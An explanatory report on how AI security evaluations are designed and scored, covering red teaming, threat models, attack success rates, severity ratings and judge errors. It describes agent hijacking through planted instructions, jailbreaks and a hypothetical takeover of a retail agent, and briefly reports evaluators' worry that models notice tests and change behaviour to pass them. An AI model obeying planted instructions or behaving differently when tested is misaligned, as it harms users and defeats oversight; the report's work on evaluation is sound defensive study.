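# Open Questions in Designing AI Security Evaluations: Scoring, Testers and Risk Thresholds

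## What is an AI security evaluation, and what must its designers decide?

An AI security evaluation is a structured test of whether someone can attack or misuse an AI system, or get material help from it in attacking something else. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims) also run evaluations. Depending on the results, a developer may fix a flaw and test again, make the model decline certain tasks for the general public, or postpone a release (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern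 how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports, so much depends on choices that each designer makes alone.

### Three kinds of test

Some evaluations treat the AI system as the target of an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts the attacker's goals into disrupting the service, bending its output to the attacker's purpose, and extracting private information. One prominent current attack is agent hijacking. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or changing records. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent may read, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. This can work because instructions and data reach a language model through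 the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as a command.

In safeguard tests, the attacker is instead the user. Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or account monitoring, are meant to stop misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

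In a capability test, evaluators measure what the model could do for an attacker in a dangerous field, mainly cyber attack, biology or chemistry. They may give the model questions and tasks, or run an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without the AI system. If a model has little dangerous ability, a weakness in its safeguards matters less.

People mix these kinds up in practice. After a workshop with academics, officials and companies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reported that many people use "red teaming" (discussed below) and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. The confusion matters because a model that refuses a biology question may still be capable of answering it. CSET suggests that a safeguard test should perhaps always include a version of the model without safeguards, so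 that testers can compare the two.

The words "security" and "safety" are also used inconsistently. At a workshop summarised on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Casey Ellis of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd observed that software researchers tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, another bug-reporting company, defines AI security as protecting the AI system from the world and AI safety as protecting the world from the AI system. By her definition, only tests of attacks on the AI system concern security. Official usage is broader. Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, yet UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with harmful use of models, which Cohen would call a safety matter. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST discusses agents that pursue misaligned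 objectives as a matter of agent security.

### From war games to language models

Many of these evaluations rely on red teaming, in which testers act as a system's adversary to find its failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency began using red teams on classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in June 1997 it played the attacker in Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced Defense Department exercise with mock cyber attacks.

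Military red teams looked for weaknesses, but they also challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have kept only the search for weaknesses, since they mostly test models they have already built.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call for red teaming in AI, listed among its open questions which skills it takes to undermine an AI system, how common those skills are, and how the answers should shape the attacker that a test assumes. Designers still answer those questions differently. Interest in red teaming widened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a very large public exercise.

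### Where the analogy with computer security breaks down

A conventional red team has a fairly clear job, which is to get into a network or machine it has no authority to enter. Red teaming an AI system is harder for several reasons.

An AI model can respond differently to the same input on each run, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the model is secure. In early experiments by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, repeated attempts raised the average success rate of hijacking attacks from 57% to 80%, according to the software vendor Weights & Biases. Those figures are dated, and NIST reports that CAISI has since worked with data from a large public competition against newer models. But a test that allows one attempt per attack will still understate what an attacker who keeps trying can do. Evaluators also told NPR that they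 worry about models that, unlike conventional software, increasingly notice a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

There is also no agreed list of faults for AI systems. Software security has shared catalogues, one of general types of weakness and another of individual flaws in particular products. Vassilev and colleagues similarly give reference numbers to classes of AI attack, but they offer the scheme as a starting point, and it catalogues what attackers do, not what counts as a failure. What counts as a failure depends on context: legal advice from a general chatbot may be a fault, but a law firm might buy a system specifically to provide it.

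A programmer can often fix a conventional security flaw with a small change to the code, but AI models are harder to repair. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on robustness. Training a model to resist a known attack may not stop close variants of it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an unforeseen attack. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A designer who reruns last year's attacks on a new model therefore learns mainly whether it resists those particular attacks.

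Researchers disagree about how much AI red teaming differs from red teaming in computer security. Sinha and colleagues hold that it is a specialised branch of the same practice, and they note that computer security also has unfixable flaws, such as the Spectre weaknesses in processors. Their opponents think AI differs in kind and needs its own disclosure centres and reward programmes. Sinha and colleagues seem to have the better argument about the scope of a test, because an attacker will target whichever part is weakest, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. They draw on a review of 99 AI and 69 computer-security papers on red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target or exploiting its conventional software, and none of the computer-security papers reported exploiting an AI component, so either kind of team alone would miss part of a modern AI product.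 Computer security offers less help with scoring, because a break-in is usually obvious, while somebody has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful.

### The chain of decisions

Designers start with the evaluation's purpose. A company that sells a chatbot may want to keep false or banned content out of its product, while a national-security body cares about harm to a whole society. UK AISI also tests models so that governments understand emerging risks early. The purpose also determines what designers test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes a set of questions for designers, including what artefact they are evaluating. A model alone and the same model connected to a company's email are different artefacts with different weaknesses.

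Designers must next define the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. In a survey of red-teaming tools, CSET treats this as the design choice that shapes all the others, and gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank would give the team lockpicks and rope if it feared burglars, but personnel files if it feared someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault. A team with lockpicks will learn nothing about whether employees can be fooled, and the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

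A threat model for misuse also needs a stated baseline, such as internet search or models already released. The risk a model adds beyond that baseline is called marginal risk. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether the attacker could have found the same content with a web search.

The access testers get should follow from the threat model, but in practice the developer decides it. Some attackers can only send queries. Others can alter the documents a model reads, its training data or the model itself, and attackers also differ in how much they know about its inner workings. Time is also a form of access, and testers work to deadlines that real attackers don't have. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release but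 received four. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Designers must also decide who or what will carry out the attacks. Crowdsourced testing is open to many loosely selected participants, through events, competitions, paid crowd work or open bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents in a one-month public competition. An expert team is a small group selected for knowledge of attack methods or of a dangerous field such as biology. Software can also carry out attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated arrangement in which one model attacks the target and another acts as the judge.

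Testers need attack goals specific enough that someone can judge whether the testers met them. UK AISI advises developers to turn their own policies into requirements. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The designer still has to choose how many goals to include and how serious they should be, and both choices greatly affect the test.

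A judge, which may be a person, a program or a model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could run tests directly. Over half of the evaluation tools used an AI model as judge, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were. This threatens validity, or how well a test measures what it claims to measure, because AI judges make mistakes and may miss the mistakes of other AI systems.

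Evaluators can report the judged attempts as a number or in writing. The number is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. ASRs are easy to compare, but the comparison is valid only if the tests were comparable. A written report describes individual flaws and may give each a severity rating, which grades how bad it would be if someone exploited the flaw. CSET notes that summary figures compress the variation between individual attempts, while complete logs can overwhelm the people who have to act on them.

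An evaluation result needs a limit to be measured against. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, usually stated in terms of its likelihood and severity. Several developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches them, in a policy called a frontier safety framework. Technical guidance does not supply the limit. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because, they say, it depends too much on the application. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

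The last decision is whether to release the system, restrict it, repair it or wait. UK AISI wants developers to write down why their evidence, together with a plan for regular retesting, satisfies the requirements they began with. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case cannot rest only on testers having found no weaknesses because, as CSET stresses, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

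### One agent, two verdicts

Suppose a retailer plans to have an AI agent handle customer service. The agent would read incoming messages, look up accounts, issue refunds and change contact details. The retailer asks two experienced designers, Ruiz and Holm, whether it should launch. They agree on the threat model, an outsider with no inside knowledge who wants money or customer data and can send unlimited messages. Both give their testers the same copy of the agent with dummy accounts. They also use the same list of attack goals, which ranges from getting a refund slightly outside policy to taking over a customer's account.

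Ruiz opens her test to anyone who registers. A program compares the account records and the agent's replies with the list of goals, then calculates an attack success rate across the whole list. The product managers have approved a low ceiling on that rate in advance. Her participants achieve only a few minor goals, so the rate stays under the ceiling and the agent passes.

Holm hires a small team with experience in attacking agents. Its members read the transcripts themselves and write up each flaw with a severity rating. After long preparation, they take over a test account. The method fails on many tries, but it works again when Holm asks for a repeat. The retailer's head of fraud has set a limit that no finding may reach the top severity rating, and the agent fails it.

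Neither designer has made a mistake. Under Ruiz's scoring, Holm's takeover would add one achieved goal to a long list, probably too little to exceed her ceiling. Under Holm's limit, the agent would still have passed on Ruiz's evidence, since nobody in her crowd managed a takeover. Reversing the verdict required changing both the testers and the scoring and limit. With another agent, the crowd might have been the harsher test, if one of its many members had found a simple trick that the specialists never thought to try.

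With more testing, the retailer would learn how often the takeover works. It would still have to decide whether faster service justifies an occasional stolen account, and whether the product managers or the head of fraud should make the final decision.

Designers of real evaluations disagree about the same choices. They differ on whether a result should be a written finding that explains a flaw or a number that allows comparison. They also differ on whether an open crowd or a selected expert team better shows what attackers can do, and on who should decide how much risk is too much.

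## What does a written finding show that a score does not?

Written findings are the older way of reporting results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers traditionally used red teaming to learn about a system's weaknesses qualitatively, but now increasingly use it to calculate attack success rates. One reason to keep written findings is that a single failure can prove a lot.

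### One failure is enough

The existence-proof argument is that a single reproducible failure proves a flaw exists. Suppose the retailer in the example above had promised that no outsider could take over a customer's account through its agent. Holm's team took over a test account and did it again on request, which would disprove that promise no matter how many other attempts failed.

Failed attempts prove much less than successful ones. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So an attack that works 1% of the time could still fail in all 300 of the testers' tries, and a criminal who then sent 300 messages would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the attack that the testers tried. Both limits support CSET's warning that red teaming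 cannot show that a system has no flaws.

But an existence proof applies only to one version of a system under particular settings. The retailer can't learn from it alone how often customers will lose accounts or whether a competitor's agent is any better. The proof also works only if everyone accepts that the result was a failure, which is easy with a stolen account but much harder with a paragraph of text.

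### Failures nobody listed

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming is a different activity from benchmarking. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018 and which had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. It argues that benchmarks are useful for comparing several models on the same data, but that they measure harms somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, people first have to work out what could go wrong.

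In one operation, the team asked whether a scammer could connect a language model to ordinary speech software and have it talk victims into risky behaviour. In another, which involved no attacker, the testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, and studied how a chatbot responded. They were still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable response from a risky one, so they had no answer key from which to calculate a score.

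A written finding can also reflect where a system is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. Its benchmark score is the same in both, but a mistake in a patient summary could do far more damage.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for that behaviour. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the case shows that testers had to notice the problem before anyone could measure it.

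*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six open-ended exercises on models from 2023 and earlier, and in every one the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is suggestive but weak evidence of how often open-ended testing finds what other methods miss, because the six cases came from public reports and news stories, and a company has little reason to publicise an exercise that found nothing. Open-ended testing also isn't necessarily broad. In one of the exercises, testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

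### What a usable finding contains

Microsoft's team describes each failure with a template that covers the system, the actor (an attacker or an ordinary user), the techniques and steps used, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. OpenAI asks its testers for the exact prompts and outputs, a category, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* adds questions about the testers' resources and access, and about whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. The table below combines these requirements and applies them to Holm's account takeover, using invented details.

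| What to record | Holm's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The agent's build number, the model inside it and the tools connected to it | To check whether a later version still has the flaw |
| Settings | The retailer's instructions to the model, its sampling settings and the active filters | The same model may behave differently under other settings |
| Access | Customer messages only, with no inside knowledge | To judge whether a real outsider could do the same |
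| Input and output | Complete transcripts and account logs | To check the judge's decision |
| Reproducibility | Two successes in 60 attempts | To tell a rare failure from a routine one |
| Harm | Control of a customer's account, rated at the top severity, with reasons | To decide whether to launch |

A good written finding about an AI system usually needs a number in its reproducibility entry. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, a single picture of a male boss would have shown nothing, so they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

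The meaning of a finding also depends on which version of the model testers can access. Ahmad and colleagues point out that tests of an early model without its safeguards don't show how safe the released product will be.

Supporters of written findings often say that these findings explain the cause of a failure, and Microsoft's own cases suggest that this is true for ordinary software but much less so for models. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The report identifies the weakness by its number in the software industry's shared catalogue, and the product's developers fixed it by updating the component and isolating it from the network. In another case, the team got a vision language model (VLM), which can read images, to produce content that could aid illegal activity. The report describes that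 weakness as "insufficient VLM safety training". From that description, a developer would know roughly where to work but not what to change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that after one harmful output, testers may not know how likely the same prompt is to cause another, why it worked, or which other approaches would have a similar effect. So a written finding about a model often describes the circumstances and consequences of a harmful output better than it explains the causes.

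### Severity ratings

A severity rating is a compromise between a description and a number. The simplest kind is a scale such as low, medium and high, which OpenAI offers its testers as one option. The software industry uses a more elaborate one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws from 0 to 10.

To produce a CVSS score, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and each answer carries a fixed weight. Version 3.1 had a formula that anyone can work through by hand. For a flaw that damages only the component containing it, the calculation is:

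Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Easier attacks get higher exploitability weights. For example, the attack vector weight is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that needs physical access. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The analyst adds exploitability to impact, caps the sum at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. If there is no impact, the score is zero.

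A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's private data without logging in has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, and an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, which gives a score of 7.5. If the attack works only after a user clicks on something, the last exploitability weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 6.5, which moves the flaw from the high category in CVSS to medium. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup based on experts' comparisons of example flaws, but kept the scale.

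CVSS fits AI systems awkwardly. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a short guide to one proposed adaptation, explains that CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code, while the severity of an AI flaw depends on how people deploy the system. AIVSS starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. A hijacked agent that only drafts replies for an employee to approve would be a nuisance, but one that issues refunds unsupervised could cost a lot of money. The scheme is young, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, announced version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP presents the score as one data point for deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

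Averaging scores on these scales can be misleading, even though they look like measurements. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the documentation for a tool that ranks AI systems by risk, warns against doing arithmetic with CVSS scores because they are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. The gap between 2.0 and 5.0 need not equal the gap between 4.0 and 7.0. The tool therefore sorts scores and groups them into bins.

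An average severity score depends on the number assigned to each level. If low, medium, high and critical are numbered 1 to 4, system A, with one low and one critical finding, averages 2.5. System B, with two high findings, averages 3 and looks worse. But the scale only puts the levels in order, so critical could also count as 10. A's average would then be 5.5 and A would look worse, although no finding's rating had changed. More thorough testing can also make a system look safer, because reporting ten more trivial flaws lowers the average severity.

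Counting the findings at each severity level avoids both problems, as does reporting the worst finding. Holm's rule that no finding may reach the top severity was therefore a sound use of the scale, even if one disagrees with where the head of fraud set the limit.

### When raters disagree

A severity rating is useful only to the extent that people agree on what the harm is and how dangerous it is. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* calls risks "consentive" when people agree on these points, as with leaked private information, and "dissentive" when they don't, as with hate speech. Of the 104 research papers it surveys, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. These counts cover research up to early 2024, before attacks on agents became so prominent. The survey argues that this imbalance is misplaced effort, partly because training against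 contested harms has made some models refuse harmless requests.

The survey acknowledges that real risks lie on a spectrum, and even its clear cases can be doubtful. For example, it counts code with security holes as unacceptable in any situation, but a computer security teacher might ask for such code. The distinction is still useful in planning a test, because an account log and one competent judge can settle whether Holm's team took over an account, while a contested output needs several raters and a record of why they differed.

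*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure developed at Google DeepMind for contested outputs. The study mainly covered social harm, not security, and the model it tested is now outdated, but the method would suit any test that relies on human judgement. In January 2024, participants held 8,360 adversarial conversations with a proprietary model. Each attacker received a generated instruction with up to five elements: a rule to break, how hard to push, a type of use to imitate, a topic to choose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The instructions were meant to spread attacks evenly instead of letting people drift towards familiar ones.

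Two raters then judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and wrote down their reasons. Weidinger and colleagues matched raters to the subject. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, fact-checkers rated those on public affairs, and the researchers planned to have members of a targeted group rate attacks on that group. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a third rating with an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

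Matching raters to the targeted group made a modest difference to their judgments. Raters from the group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For raters outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% but its results table gives 39%. The table also gives 41% for these outside raters on each of the two rules, so 39% is much more believable. The gap between the two groups of raters was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could easily have been due to chance. Matching attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference to how often they succeeded.

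Agreement between raters remained limited, with Weidinger and colleagues reporting a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so their raters disagreed about half as much as people rating at random would have. They call this reasonable and in line with earlier work, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67. Reducing the four-point scale to yes or no lowered alpha slightly, to 0.47.

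The written reasons make that number useful. Some raters had read the instructions differently, for instance on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke a rule, and clearer instructions could fix that. Others disagreed about responsibility, with some blaming the attacker when the model behaved well at first and gave in later. Clearer instructions can settle that dispute only if somebody first decides which view is right. A success rate would not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

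More recent evidence suggests that many designers still lack a procedure for such cases. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming. Some had encountered outputs that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Others weren't sure whether dangerous-sounding instructions counted if they were wrong and unusable. One interviewee had trouble judging prompts about cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

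Only eight of the 22 interviewees reported that people checked any of the outputs, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Fifteen were doctoral students and three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about company practice. But companies can use public datasets too, and when they do, they adopt the dataset creators' decisions about doubtful cases.

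### Turning findings into tests

Critics of written findings have good practical objections. CSET observes that people can't readily compare one exercise with another, or even say which system had the better red team. Progress is also hard to track, because next year's testers may have different skills and look in different places. Outsiders often can't audit the findings. Only three of the six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* led to public examples of harmful behaviour. Developers have a real reason for secrecy, since a published jailbreak may help attackers, but secrecy also lets them choose which findings the public sees. Evaluators' complaints to NPR in 2026 suggest that there are still no reporting standards.

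The usual reply is to convert findings into tests that a developer can run repeatedly. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. Staff first decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. OpenAI then uses the testers' prompts to generate a larger set, and an automated judge scores the model's responses.

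OpenAI did this in 2023 with DALL-E 3, an image generator it has since replaced. Open-ended testing had exposed gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts based on the testers' originals. A language model passed users' requests to DALL-E 3, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it acceptably. OpenAI could then repeat the test on new versions quickly and cheaply.

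Turning written findings into automated tests is a sensible way to check that an old flaw hasn't returned, but it loses a good deal of information. The DALL-E 3 test judged the text that went into the image generator, so it couldn't measure how harmful the resulting picture would have been. OpenAI also built tests only for selected areas. Findings that are hard to score automatically are the most likely to be left out, and these may include the most serious ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues find AI judges adequate for simple tasks such as detecting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related subjects.

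Scores also tend to leave out long conversations. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only with single prompts and responses, even though some failures appear only after several exchanges. A score usually reduces the severity rating and the reasons for it to a pass or a fail, and it omits any rater's dissent.

Generated variants can also make a test look broader than it is. One interviewee said that a widely used dataset listed over 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences were rewordings of the same action.

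A developer can limit these losses by keeping the original report with the test and by continuing to have people probe the system without a list of what to check. Microsoft's team put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of red teaming and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. A test made from the previous round's findings would probably miss them.

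## When does a numerical score measure security?

A developer that turns its findings into repeatable tests gets numerical scores, which are more useful than written findings for some purposes. Scores make it easier to compare models. UK AISI used scores on cyber tasks to estimate that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Repeated scores can also show a trend. A score can also serve as the trigger in a capability threshold, which leaves less room for argument about whether a model has crossed it.

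All of these uses assume that the score measures something beyond the test itself. That assumption often fails, even when everybody has counted correctly.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Doctors care about the survival rate in a drug trial mainly because it estimates the chances of future patients. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate the same way. The attack goals in a test are a sample, and the ASR is an estimate of a probability that a threat model defines. Their definition has three parts:

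- a success criterion, s, which equals 1 if a response really is the kind of failure the test is about and 0 if it isn't
- a distribution of attack goals, D, which fixes what attackers want and how often they want it
- conditions, C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints

For a single attempt at each goal, the quantity of interest is

α = P(s = 1), for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C

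Nobody can observe α directly, so the designer writes a finite list of goals to stand in for D, chooses a judge to stand in for s, and calculates the ASR from those.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each is measured validly. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading, however many patients were enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues found similar comparisons in well-cited research on jailbreaks.

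### How many tries count as one

Because an ASR counts goals and not attacks, somebody has to decide how 50 tries at one goal become a single yes or no. Many researchers count the goal as achieved if any try worked. With p again standing for the chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try, about 10% for ten, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

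In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their new jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival, both against a version of Meta's Llama 2. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each harmful request and scored the most promising one. For the rival, they scored a single response. The new method may well be better, but these two numbers can't show it, because a request that works one time in a hundred would nearly always count as a success with 392 tries and nearly always as a failure with one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods 392 tries.

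Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each of the 160 requests from that study to a Llama 2 model 50 times with no jailbreak, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on the same model, although with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. Llama 2 is long out of date, so these figures don't describe the robustness of current models. But allowing many tries per request can still inflate a jailbreak's score on any model whose answers vary from run to run.

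An average over single tries can also hide a large difference between systems. Suppose two systems each have a single-try attack success rate of 20%. On the first, attacks always succeed for a fifth of the goals and never for the rest, so an attacker with 49 tries per goal still achieves only 20% of them. On the second, attacks succeed on a fifth of tries for every goal, so the same attacker achieves practically all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries varied widely.

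The difference also matters for repairs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to draft federal guidance on benchmarks, points out that a developer can work on a fixed, identifiable set of failures. The developer has much less to work with if the failures change from run to run.

The threat model determines the right value of K. The outsider in the earlier retailer example can send unlimited messages, so a single-try success rate would understate the danger. If the retailer closed accounts after a few suspicious messages, a small K would be more realistic. It also matters whether the attacker can recognise a success. A thief knows when a refund arrives, but someone who wants technical instructions and lacks the training to check them may be unable to pick the one correct answer out of 392.

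### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has been perfect. Real judges miss some successes and count some failures as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. For single tries, the ASR that a tester should expect is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet one looks clearly safer than the other. The table shows the calculation for 100 goals, using error rates derived from their figures.

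| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals truly achieved | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failures the judge wrongly counts | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct decisions by the judge | 80 | 80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge causes the entire 14-point gap, but a report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy, 80% for each system, would hide this. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent the problem, because the judge makes different mistakes on different outputs.

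A judge's errors can depend on the model being tested and the attack method. One team noticed that their judges often scored a particular kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, as a successful attack, but rarely made the same error with other models. Other researchers have found that AI judges favour their own outputs. Some attack methods also tend to make a model invent nonsense, which common judges sometimes count as harmful.

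False positives distort the score most when a system is well defended. Suppose attackers really achieve 1% of their goals, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, which would be respectable for an automated judge. The expected measured attack success rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. Repeated tries make the error much larger. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 392 harmless responses to a request have a 98% chance of producing at least one apparent success. If one success is enough to count an attack as successful, a perfectly secure system would have a measured attack success rate of about 98%.

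A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and the result for system B is also 0.5. To estimate the error rates, someone must hand-label a separate sample of responses for each system and each attack method. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. Few jailbreak studies assess their judges for each target model, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, and fewer publish the results. However, UK AISI has published a statistical framework for checking an AI judge's reliability within the same analysis that answers the main research question.

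### Test items that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, a score doesn't measure security if the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were meant to cover 16 kinds of content that large providers' policies restrict. Without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with at least 80% in some categories. Either these models had almost no safeguards, or many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One was for an explanation of how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

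Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported a jailbreak success rate above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, as a sign that OpenAI's ban wasn't working. But if a model refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine requests, the jailbreak success rate would be 0.90, even though the model might be following the policy exactly. The seven borderline requests also raise the problem of contested harms, which no scoring formula can settle.

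The mix of goals affects the score even when every goal is a real violation. Adding easy, minor goals raises the attack success rate, and adding very hard ones lowers it, even if the system hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want designers to describe the distribution of goals before they write the list.

### Ten runs of a network attack

Even if the designer has handled all of this well, the score can be off by chance, and security evaluations often involve few runs because each one costs a lot.

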